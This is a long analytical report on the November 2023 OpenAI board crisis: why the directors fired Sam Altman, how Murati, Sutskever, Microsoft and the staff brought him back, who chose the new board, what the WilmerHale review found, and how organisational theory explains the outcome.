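Press reports at the time named two people who had turned down the chief executive job. Nat Friedman had run GitHub, the code-hosting site, after Microsoft bought it. Nadella knew him well, and appointing him might have reassured Microsoft. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies, and knew many of the industry's researchers and investors.

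Friedman's and Wang's refusals to become chief executive are weak evidence of loyalty to Altman. Both did business among the same founders and investors as Altman, and Scale had gone through Y Combinator while he was its president. But the job was so unattractive that a stranger to Altman might have declined it too. The new chief executive would have had to defend a decision whose grounds nobody had published, in front of employees who were openly asking for Altman back.

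### The call with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could have supplied an entire management team. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela had left senior roles at OpenAI in 2020 over differences about how to run an AI company, and a merger might have put him in charge of OpenAI, The Information reported.

Most of what is known about the proposal comes from Sutskever. At the trial, he confirmed that it was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, according to Reuters. He said in his deposition that Toner told the other directors about it on a board call that Saturday, or possibly Sunday. On a second call, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis. Sutskever remembered that Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify, and that the discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

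Sutskever and Toner disagree about her part in the board's call with Anthropic about a merger. In his deposition, Sutskever said he didn't know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of a merger than he was, and that Toner was the most supportive. When the deposition became public, Toner posted that she had not set up the call and that he was wrong about the other directors' support. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her post.

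Toner didn't write her post under oath, as Sutskever testified, but she was in a better position to know whether she had arranged the call. They may honestly disagree about whether directors supported the proposal, since a director who asks interested questions can sound like a supporter to a colleague who hates the idea. The conflict between their accounts remains unresolved, though neither disputes that the call took place.

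In Toner's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer drew attention to her possible connections with Anthropic. She had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as had Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. D'Angelo, another director, also had a link to Anthropic. His company, Quora, offered Anthropic's models in its chatbot product, Poe, and Altman had objected to this because Anthropic was a competitor, according to extracts from Toner's deposition in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). Either connection could have made the call easier to arrange, but nothing published shows that either did.

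A merger would have been hard to complete even if Anthropic had been willing. Microsoft's first investment agreement had given it approval rights over mergers, and if those rights still applied, it could have blocked one. Anthropic's backers included Amazon and Google, Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. Employees who already wanted Altman back would have had to accept a competitor as their boss.

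Sutskever was against it too. "I just didn't want to," he said when the lawyer asked why. One possible reason is in his memo about Altman, where he wrote that Amodei had once wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He also testified that he thought Amodei's conditions were unfair. The three independents could have outvoted Sutskever, but he was the only director still working at OpenAI, and they would have been putting someone he did not want there in charge of his laboratory.

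### Emmett Shear

The board announced Shear's appointment on Sunday evening. In a memo to staff, the directors praised his "unique mix of skills, expertise and relationships". He had run a large technology company and taken no part in OpenAI's quarrels. He had also said publicly that AI development should slow down. That view might have appealed to directors responsible for OpenAI's mission, but it was unlikely to win over employees building its products.

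Shear's relationships were less useful than the memo implied. He had known Altman since 2005 and was a friend of Chesky, but Chesky was helping Altman. Nadella had never met Shear, and Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy". Shear could talk to Altman's side more easily than the directors could, but he had no comparable standing with the researchers who were threatening to leave.

Shear wrote that he had checked why the board removed Altman before taking the job, and that it was not over any specific disagreement about safety. But the press soon reported that he was threatening to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Both accounts may be true if the directors had told him their reasons without showing him any documents. His promise of an independent investigation was reasonable for a newcomer, but it meant that the board's own chief executive was treating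 the case against Altman as unproven.

### Why the directors said so little

All four directors signed the memo announcing Shear's appointment, which explained the firing a little more fully. They wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they still gave no examples. Murati, who was still dealing with Microsoft, texted Nadella that she was not signing what appears to have been this statement.

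The directors had difficulty making their case partly because they objected to a pattern rather than a single incident. Altman could have offered an innocent explanation for almost any one incident, so the directors had to present several together, with dates and evidence, which is hard to do in a short statement or an angry meeting.

The directors had no written case for the firing that they could give to anyone. Sutskever's memo came closest, but he had sent it as a disappearing message, a precaution that helped keep the plan secret but made the firing harder to defend afterwards. Lawyers later had copies, but the directors may not have had one to show Shear or Nadella that weekend, and showing it would have exposed Murati as a source.

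By Sunday evening the directors had explained their decision to Murati, who told Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. The explanation came three days after they had asked her to take his job, and by then she was working for his return.

Legal caution probably mattered as well, since if Altman came back, the directors could lose whatever protection the company might have given them. Altman, who was also worried about lawsuits, texted Murati that he was willing to walk away but wondered whether the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me". If both sides expected to go to court, their lawyers would have had good reason to discourage detailed statements, although it is not clear what advice the board received.

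Other people offered their own explanations for the firing. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) noted speculation about a clash over the pace of AI development or a new technical breakthrough. According to the New Yorker investigation *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), Reid Hoffman suggested to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the firing might be due to "effective-altruism craziness". Nadella had good reason to listen to Hoffman, who was a Microsoft director and had sat on OpenAI's board until that spring. Hoffman had not taken part in the board's decision, but Nadella had barely spoken to the independent directors who had.

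Toner rejected the safety explanation in December, when she told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust. She also wrote that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). The directors could have told employees and Nadella both things on the Friday without naming Murati or accusing Altman of any particular lie. That could at least have weakened the rumour that a few people frightened of AI had tried to stop the company.

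### How Murati changed sides

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours, beginning on the Sunday. During one of the directors' meetings he asked her to indicate whether things looked "directionally good or bad", because Nadella and others were anxious. "Sam this is very bad," she replied. She told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night, that it would not be her, and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". (Field puts the exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning, but that can hardly be San Francisco time, because Nadella had already named Shear in a public post before midnight there.)

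Murati had become a broker between the board and Altman, and she was using the position to help him. When the directors discussed their plans with her, she told Altman, and through him the information reached Microsoft. The directors had feared such a leak before the firing, when secrecy still protected them, but now they could not run the company without talking to its managers.

She was also in direct contact with Microsoft. Early on Monday she told Kevin Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". "For real this time?" he asked, and she said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed "our petition". Later that morning she asked Nadella to make a public statement supporting the whole team. She worried about losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who had started his own AI company.

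This fits her later testimony under oath that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She did not take back her criticism of Altman. When lawyers asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied, "Not always" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She said the problems continued after he came back. In a statement to Farrow and Marantz, she stood by everything she had told the board.

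She described her concerns as "completely management related", whereas the directors had heard the same complaints as reasons to remove him.

Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing, and said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's texts show that she was far from passive by Sunday, although she may have seemed so to the directors, who weren't seeing the messages. Toner also had a reason to blame Murati, because the board's plan had depended on her but the board had told her about it only the night before the firing.

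Toner complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the firing. This complaint is harder to dismiss. If Murati had told them, some might have hesitated to sign the letter, or they might have turned on her too.

Murati may also have had a more personal reason to be careful. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman conveyed to her that his allies were "going all out" and "finding bad things" to damage the reputations of Murati and others who had moved against him. The claim comes from one unnamed person with knowledge of the conversation, and Altman does not recall it. If it is accurate, Murati had to consider what might happen to her if she stood with the board and Altman won. But the conversation may have come after she changed sides, and the danger to the company could have been enough to persuade her.

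In June 2026 Murati discussed the episode again with Bloomberg's Emily Chang. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports that she said OpenAI would have "imploded" without her involvement, while Shopifreaks reports that she said this would have happened without Altman's return. She may have meant both, since her involvement largely consisted of helping him return. She also said that she should have pushed harder for more information, a better transition plan and more transparency. When Chang asked whether she still trusted Altman, she avoided the question.

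### How Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever's change of heart damaged the board's credibility more, because he had voted for the firing and written much of the case for it. He was also a friend of Brockman's and had officiated at his wedding in 2019. Heath reported that when a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had withdrawn his support, he said, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

Sutskever, one of the four board members who had fired Altman, had not expected employees to care much either way, and he was slow to learn that he was wrong. He testified that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to take in Altman and the staff, according to Reuters. Altman, who told Farrow and Marantz that he spent more than 12 hours a day on calls that weekend, knew of the plan much earlier.

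Heath explains that Brad Lightcap had calculated that buying out the employees' equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares and $29 billion with them, so his shares were worth about $4 billion. This difference also accounts for the two estimates of Microsoft's costs that came up at the trial. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the firing he had not been concerned about losing his equity. A stake that large is hard to ignore, but he had already put it at risk by voting to remove Altman, so greed alone cannot explain both decisions.

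Personal appeals may have moved him too. The Wall Street Journal reported that week that Brockman's wife, Anna, had wept and pleaded with him at OpenAI's offices to change his mind. By Monday morning he could also see hundreds of colleagues preparing to leave the laboratory he had helped to found, which would have troubled him even if he had never met the Brockmans.

Sutskever did not change his mind about Altman's behaviour. In 2026 he still told the court that it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. But after he signed the letter, the only board members who still supported the firing were Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, none of whom had ever worked at OpenAI. They could no longer cite the chief scientist's support when employees asked what three outsiders knew about the company.

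### Toner's remark about the mission

At a meeting after the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever, who was there, confirmed her reply in his deposition and thought she had put it "even more directly than that". Robison reported that Toner defended the idea a few weeks later, saying that even OpenAI's destruction might "align with the mission".

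OpenAI's 2018 charter gives her some support. In it, the company promised to try to build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence, but also to "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". It also promised to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project came close to succeeding first. On this reading, the directors had to be willing to lose the company if keeping it would make safe and beneficial AI less likely. If they believed that Altman could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, and that they could not supervise him, they could argue that losing OpenAI was better than leaving him in control of it.

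If a board must always reinstate a chief executive whose departure would ruin the company, then any chief executive can make himself impossible to remove by becoming indispensable to the staff and investors. A board that wants a real power to dismiss its chief executive has to be prepared, at least sometimes, to accept the damage his departure would cause.

People outside the company had already considered that the directors might sacrifice the business. Before the firing, the journalist Casey Newton asked Toner whether she would use her power under the charter to halt work on artificial general intelligence. He wrote in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that she demurred, partly because his question had made it sound as if she could shut down the whole company.

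But the charter shows only that destroying OpenAI could be right in some circumstances. To convince the executives, Toner also had to show that those circumstances existed, and the directors would not give the executives the evidence. She has since said that the decision was about trust and supervision, not slowing the company down. Those can be good reasons to replace a chief executive, but justifying the loss of the company as well takes a much stronger case.

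The work would also have continued if OpenAI had collapsed. Its researchers could have moved to Microsoft, which already had a licence to the technology, or to Google or Musk's company, none of which was controlled by a charity's board. The directors would have lost their influence over the research without making it any safer, and Altman might have led it anyway. Toner later testified that Microsoft's offer had changed how the directors thought about the mission.

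The executives also had little reason to be patient with the argument, because the directors were asking them to keep the company running while telling them that its ruin might be acceptable. Murati told Altman that the board members "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep his "hand" off "agi". Her summary was hostile, but managers who believed it had good reason to look for help elsewhere.

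Toner did not persuade Sutskever, even though he had voted with her and had told another director that he didn't think Altman should have his "finger on the button". He testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right, but that at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'".

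## Who chose the new board, and what did each side get?

By the morning of Tuesday 21 November, the directors were negotiating over who would replace them. Altman could not appoint anyone, and the three independent directors still had the votes to refuse him. While Shear talked to the directors, Altman spent part of the day asking Microsoft's executives which candidates they could accept.

### The names in the message thread

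Altman texted Nadella and Scott that morning with "a positive update, ish", and later said things looked "reasonably positive" for a board of five. Nadella asked whether the plan was still Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, one other person "and you three". Altman confirmed Summers and said the other seats were undecided, GeekWire reported. "You three" presumably included Altman, so Nadella seems to have believed on the last day of the crisis that Altman would both run the company and sit on its board.

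The thread first became public with most names blacked out, and an unredacted version came out when Nadella testified in May 2026. Altman had asked about one candidate, apparently Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella said no, and Scott added, "Strong strong no." Scott then suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive and venture investor, but Nadella pointed out that Gordon had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

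OpenAI might have had its own reasons to avoid them, since Google and Amazon both backed Anthropic, but Nadella said he was concerned about competition with Microsoft.

Nadella added Brad Smith to the thread, and the three Microsoft executives together suggested 11 people for the board. Many came from companies the executives knew. Smith proposed Leslie Kilgore, a former Netflix executive, and Scott approved, noting that she had been on the board of LinkedIn, where he used to work. Scott also suggested LinkedIn's former chief executive, Jeff Weiner. Nadella proposed Ursula Burns, formerly of Xerox, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation.

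None of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked him why, he said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up", according to GeekWire.

Nadella was accused of vetting a charity's directors. He replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's views. The outcome gives both sides some support. Greene did not get a seat after Microsoft objected, though nobody has shown that the directors would otherwise have chosen her. But none of the 11 people Microsoft suggested joined the first new board, and only Desmond-Hellmann ever became a director. Microsoft also failed to keep out the one person Smith warned against.

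### Why Smith worried about Summers

Later that day Altman proposed to the group a smaller board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor. Altman would be chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into the firing.

"Your future would be decided by Larry," Smith warned him. He thought Summers smart "but so mercurial", and the arrangement too risky.

Smith had reason to worry, because any two members of the three-person board could fire Altman again, and D'Angelo had already voted to do so once. Taylor was one of the two people the employees had suggested in their letter, so he was probably the newcomer Altman's side trusted most. If D'Angelo and Taylor disagreed, Summers would have the deciding vote.

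Altman replied that he would accept it, given his conversations with Summers and the state of the talks. He wrote "it's bullshit but i want to save this" and asked whether the others could live with it. By "bullshit" he may have been referring to Summers, his own exclusion from the board or the whole deal. Nadella asked for Summers' phone number to call him that night.

Altman was probably passing on the best terms the directors would offer when he said he would "accept" the three-person board. GeekWire describes the board as his proposal, but people don't usually say they would "accept" their own idea. There is no comparable record of the directors' side of the negotiation, so it is unclear who first suggested Summers.

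### What the directors got for their votes

The directors could still refuse to appoint anyone, and they used that power to get terms that neither Altman nor the staff had asked for.

| | What Altman or the staff had wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Altman | Altman |
| The four directors who fired him | All off the board | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left, D'Angelo stayed |
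| Board seats for Altman and Brockman | One for Altman at least, judging by "you three" | None at first |
| New directors | Taylor and Will Hurd, in the employee letter | Taylor and Summers |
| An inquiry into the firing | Not among the employees' demands | A review overseen by the new directors |

Keeping D'Angelo on the board mattered beyond his vote because he had read Sutskever's memo and knew why the board had acted. The new members would not have to rely on Altman's account of his own dismissal. Because Altman was left off the board, the three directors could also discuss him without him in the room.

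The terms still had gaps. When OpenAI announced the new board about a week later, Taylor promised a review of "the recent events" but did not promise to publish it, and the announcement did not bar Altman from rejoining the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, who could attend meetings and would presumably have heard of any plan to fire Altman again.

Altman's message to staff that day also gives some reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were neutral. He thanked them, alongside Hurd and Chesky, for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. Taylor and Summers may simply have worked hard as intermediaries, and Smith evidently did not regard Summers as a safe choice for Altman. But the two had just helped negotiate Altman's return and were about to oversee an inquiry into him.

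### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers made up the committee that ran the review. They interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. D'Angelo was not on the committee, which was sensible because he was a witness.

OpenAI announced the results of the lawyers' review on 8 March 2024. The lawyers had examined Altman's dismissal and the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board. They conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They looked at the complaints the old board had received and some further issues they found themselves.

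WilmerHale criticised the directors for firing Altman in a hurry, without warning important people, making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It found that they had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The later testimony is consistent with all of these findings.

WilmerHale's findings on the firing were more favorable to the directors than the headlines suggested. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" and that their public statement of 17 November accurately described their decision and reasons. It found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor told reporters that the breakdown involved Brockman as well as Altman, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO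 Sam Altman after investigation*.

WilmerHale's best-known finding, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", means only that the board was not obliged to dismiss him, though it may still have had good reason to. The finding is compatible with Altman having misled the directors several times, or with his having done nothing worse than communicate badly. The published summary doesn't discuss any specific incident, so readers cannot tell whether WilmerHale believed the complaints about the startup fund or the GPT-4 safety approvals.

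The committee, rather than WilmerHale, published the summary. OpenAI's announcement mentions briefings from the lawyers but no written report. Others have assumed that one exists. For example, PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026) states, citing Reuters, that OpenAI "has not made the report public".

In February 2026 Musk asked the court to keep the review out of the trial. He argued that OpenAI wanted to present a one-sided summary while limiting how far he could test the review's breadth and independence, and that jurors might defer to a famous law firm. He largely succeeded. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed witnesses to mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not to tell the jury that a prominent firm had investigated independently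 and that OpenAI had relied on its work. She wanted to avoid a "mini-trial on the investigation itself", and did not rule on whether the investigation had been independent.

The committee had reason to want a verdict that let Altman stay, because OpenAI had already rehired him and a finding against him would have risked another staff revolt. The lawyers may still have reached their conclusions fairly, and a firm like WilmerHale has a reputation to protect. Publishing the evidence, with names removed where necessary, would have settled much of the argument.

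### Who has controlled OpenAI since

Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI announced the findings, less than four months after losing his seat, but Brockman did not. Three new directors also joined: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board's growth from three members to seven raised the number of allies D'Angelo would have needed to dismiss Altman from one to three. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, which might have helped someone in Murati's position in 2022.

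The two executives who had supplied most of the inside evidence against Altman later left OpenAI, Sutskever in May 2024 and Murati that September.

According to Fortune (2025), investors insisted to Altman that the nonprofit board must not be able to endanger their money again. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would give up its capped-profit structure. (Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, had remarked in 2019 that the cap was too high to be "terribly constraining".) In October 2025 the commercial arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Microsoft, which had to approve the change, ended up with 27% of the company.

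The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan for about a year and decided not to object. California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware issued a letter of non-objection. Under the conditions OpenAI accepted, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. A safety committee of the foundation's board oversees safety across the business and can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

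On paper, the charitable foundation still controls OpenAI, which is more than investors had wanted. But much depends on who sits on the two boards. When Taylor testified in May 2026, seven of the foundation's eight directors were also directors of the company, Courthouse News reported. The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee. Summers had resigned in November 2025 over his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Simo was no longer a director.

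The foundation's board has grown since then. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY were joining the boards of both the foundation and the company ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027. In September the foundation added Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as a director of both, but the OpenAI Foundation lists him as a non-voting observer at the company.

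The foundation has 11 directors in late 2026: Taylor as chair, Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Kolter, Vélez, Vince, Christiano, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. Nine of them also vote on the company's board. If the foundation ever had to overrule the company, most of its directors would be overruling a board they also sit on, a conflict the 2023 directors did not have.

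Altman's outside interests are also still under scrutiny. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked him for documents and a briefing about an audit committee meant to review potential conflicts of interest, including his own. The House committee was concerned that he might have used OpenAI to raise the value of other companies he had a stake in. The old directors had made a similar but narrower complaint about the startup fund.

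### A compromise or a defeat?

Many observers immediately called it a defeat. In *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, Meyer (2023) wrote that it "looks like the money won" and expected Microsoft to gain much more influence over OpenAI's decisions. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* went further, describing the nonprofit board as "entirely subordinate to Altman" and Altman as subordinate to the investors who had restored him.

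That description was too strong for the first new board. Altman had no seat on it, one of its three members had voted to fire him, and Microsoft's president considered another a danger to him. Altman's private complaints are the best evidence that the directors had won real concessions, because he was writing to allies and had no reason to pretend. Meyer also cited a report in The Verge that both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats on the larger board that would follow. Altman got a seat, but Microsoft got only an observer.

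But most of what the directors won was temporary. Altman returned to the board in March 2024, and its new members diluted D'Angelo's vote. The charity's continued control is due more to two attorneys general than to that Tuesday's agreement. D'Angelo is still on the board three years later, the only remaining director who voted to fire Altman.

The old directors lost on the central question. They had fired Altman because they did not believe they could supervise him, and they gave up their seats to people who kept him in charge. The inquiry was the one concession that could have changed this, because it gave the new directors the power and the evidence to reach their own decision. Taylor and Summers decided in Altman's favour. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell how thoroughly WilmerHale tested the complaints. If the review was thorough, the old board got the fair hearing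 it had failed to give Altman, and its case was not strong enough. If it was a formality, the old directors got very little in return for giving up their votes.

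## Did relationships decide the outcome?

Altman's relationships alone would probably not have brought him back. The directors held out against his friends all weekend and gave in only after Microsoft's offer and the employee letter had put OpenAI's survival in doubt. But without those relationships, Microsoft might have put its money and effort into keeping OpenAI stable under Murati, as Nadella first promised.

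The result has at least four possible explanations: personal ties, control of resources, the employees' financial interest and the board's poor execution. Each is partly true, so it helps to ask what we would expect to see if one of them were the main cause.

### What each explanation predicts

If personal ties were the main cause, the people closest to Altman would have acted first and taken risks without waiting for evidence. Brockman and the three researchers who resigned that Friday did so, and Chesky gave up his weekend to help. But the same explanation implies that people who distrusted Altman would have stayed neutral or opposed him, and Murati and Sutskever both helped bring him back.

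*The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, gives a less personal account of power. The book is the main statement of resource dependence theory, and argues that organisations tend to comply with whoever supplies what they need to survive. A supplier's influence depends on how badly the organisation needs the resource, how freely the supplier can decide who gets it, and whether others can provide it. OpenAI needed computing power and researchers, and could not quickly replace either. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Sutskever told the court that more computing had made the difference "between an ant and a cat", and added, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer."

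This theory predicts that the board would give way once the company was about to lose something it could not replace, regardless of who the chief executive's friends were. The timing fits that prediction. The theory also accounts for why Murati and Sutskever changed sides, since they did so because they feared for the company, not because they had come to trust Altman.

Resource dependence explains less well why the pressure was to reinstate Altman in particular. Microsoft needed a working OpenAI, and Nadella was initially willing to have Murati run it. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, and Nadella had already complained in a 2022 email that it made "no sense" to spend so much and "not have control of destiny" (WIRED).

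The theory can become circular, as Portes warned about social capital. Saylor Academy's *Power and Politics*, a management textbook, quotes Salancik and Pfeffer's definition of power as "the ability to get things done the way one wants them to be done". By that definition every winner had power, so power can't explain why they won. But OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft show that it depended on Microsoft well before the firing.

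Personal ties and resources also overlap. In a 1974 study of an American university, Salancik and Pfeffer found that the departments that brought in the most outside grants had the most power, and used that power to get a larger share of the general budget. At OpenAI, Altman brought in the money, and he did it through people he knew. Some of his apparent control of resources therefore came from his relationships.

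If the employees' financial stakes were the main cause, support for the letter should have risen with the number of shares a person held, and employees should have backed anyone who could rescue the tender offer. The near-unanimous support is what we would expect if shares mattered, but the three researchers who quit on the Friday put their own shares at risk. Sutskever, who had once turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI, also risked his stake by voting for the firing. A proper test would compare signers with non-signers by shareholding and hiring date. Nobody has published one, and it might not reveal much because so few people refused to sign.

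The popular explanation at the time was poor execution. In *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella’s response to the OpenAI board debacle* (MacLellan, 2023), governance experts said they could not judge the decision itself, but several criticized how the board carried it out, in a Friday afternoon video call without its chairman. WIRED reported that Sutskever told the court the board had also accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good".

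If the missing explanation was the main problem, people who knew the board's reasons should have stood by it. Nadella and most of the staff did not know them, and they turned against the directors. But Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than anyone, and they deserted the board too. A good explanation on the Friday might therefore have won over fewer people than the board's critics assume. (The board's mistakes still contributed to their change of heart, since the panic that frightened them was partly the board's doing.)

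Control of resources best explains why the directors gave in, and Altman's ties best explain why Microsoft acted so fast and on his behalf. Money and poor execution have more to do with the size of the revolt. Removing any one of these factors might have changed the result, so giving each a percentage of the credit makes little sense.

### What the directors did not know about the staff

In *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990), the organisational researcher David Krackhardt tested whether knowing who relies on whom is itself a source of power. He studied a firm he called Silicon Systems, which had 36 people and sold, installed and maintained information systems. He asked employees whom each of their colleagues would go to for help or advice at work, and whom each colleague considered a friend. Each respondent judged all 1,260 possible advice relationships (36 × 35, because Ann may go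 to Bob without Bob going to Ann).

Krackhardt counted a relationship as real if both people reported it. He measured how accurately each employee perceived these relationships and asked employees to rate one another's power. Those who saw the advice network more accurately were rated as more powerful, even after he allowed for their formal rank and their position in the network. He found no such link for accuracy about friendships.

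A study of one small firm cannot show whether understanding the network gives people power or powerful people simply hear more. University of Kentucky researchers later used a similar method at an espresso machine company and concluded that managers who perceive networks accurately are better at their jobs, but that result leaves the same doubt about cause and effect.

OpenAI's independent directors had little chance of getting an accurate picture of the company. According to Karen Hao's book, as 中国企业家杂志 summarises it, the board had no systematic way to learn what was going on inside the company and often relied on Altman's reports and the directors' own contacts. They believed that Murati already handled much of the daily work, so OpenAI could keep running without Altman, and that its reputation would attract a good successor.

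The directors may well have been right about who did the work, but they misjudged whom people would follow if they had to choose. *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power* (Kilduff and Krackhardt, 2008) points out that to predict resistance, you have to know whether the most powerful people in an organisation act together and whom each of them can influence, as well as who they are. The directors had correctly identified Murati and Sutskever as important, but they did not foresee that the two would end up on the same side as Brockman, or that neither could keep the staff from following him.

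Krackhardt described a comparable mistake in *The Strength of Strong Ties* (1992), a study of a union's failed attempt to organise workers at Silicon Systems. The union relied on enthusiastic supporters who had few friends in the firm, and it did not win the support of the employee who had the most friends there. Krackhardt concluded that advice ties matter more for routine work, while friendship and trust matter more in a crisis.

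This makes his 1990 finding hard to apply to OpenAI, because power at Silicon Systems went with knowledge of who sought advice from whom, while the directors misjudged loyalty. The study supports the general idea that people in authority are weaker if they don't understand the relationships among those below them, but it does not show that a better sense of the staff's loyalties would have saved this board. Altman seems to have underestimated those loyalties as well. His first thought on the Friday was to start another company, which suggests he did not expect nearly the whole staff to demand his return.

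### Three alternative histories

Suppose Altman had the same friends and colleagues, but OpenAI rented its computers from a company that, unlike Microsoft, had no stake in it and no licence to its models. His investors could still have funded a start-up, but employees who joined it would have swapped their OpenAI shares for a stake in a company that barely existed.

Many would have left anyway, but OpenAI had already survived one such departure. When Dario Amodei and his colleagues left to found Anthropic, about a third of the team that had scaled up GPT-3 went too, 中国企业家杂志 reports. OpenAI later found that most of the people who had built its training software were now at Anthropic, so Brockman developed a replacement. In 2023 the losses would have been larger and would have included Brockman.

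Without Microsoft's offer, the board would probably have kept control of a smaller and weaker company. A two-in-three chance seems a reasonable guess, given that the directors refused to reinstate Altman on the Sunday and that Toner testified about the effect of the offer. The main doubt is that the staff could still have ruined OpenAI by leaving for a dozen different employers.

If employees had disliked Altman, they would still have wanted to sell their shares, but their safest course would have been to rally behind Murati and reassure Thrive that nobody was leaving. Microsoft would probably have gone along with that.

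We can be most confident about this alternative, at least when it comes to the letter, because it is hard to imagine 745 people threatening to resign for a man most of them disliked. We can be less sure that he would have stayed out, because employees may want a chief executive they dislike to return if they think only he can raise money. One signer said more or less that about Altman.

**The same board could plausibly have published its case and had Murati's firm support.** According to 中国企业家杂志, when the directors offered Murati the interim post on the Thursday night, she accepted and said she was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft. The directors could have given her a written account with dates and examples, and she could have told the staff on Friday afternoon that some of the complaints were hers.

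Nadella could then have backed her without looking foolish, and fewer employees might have signed the letter. But Brockman would still have resigned, and Altman would have disputed every incident in public. Even with a list of complaints, engineers would not have known what their shares would be worth in January.

The board would very likely have gained time, perhaps several weeks. The odds of Altman staying out would have been about even. Murati's support would have helped the board more than the document, since employees knew her and could ask her questions, though she might not have supported the board without a document.

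### Three other chief executives

Few dismissed chief executives ever return, so the cases that people remember are unusual. The three that follow are useful because they ended differently.

Market Basket is a family-owned supermarket chain in New England. In June 2014 its board dismissed the president, Arthur T. Demoulas. A rival branch of the family, led by his cousin Arthur S. Demoulas, held 50.5% of the shares and controlled the board. Most of the roughly 25,000 employees had no union, but they had a generous profit-sharing plan that they associated with Arthur T. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, customers stayed away, and the shelves emptied. In late August the rival branch agreed to sell him its shares for about $1.5 billion, and he returned.

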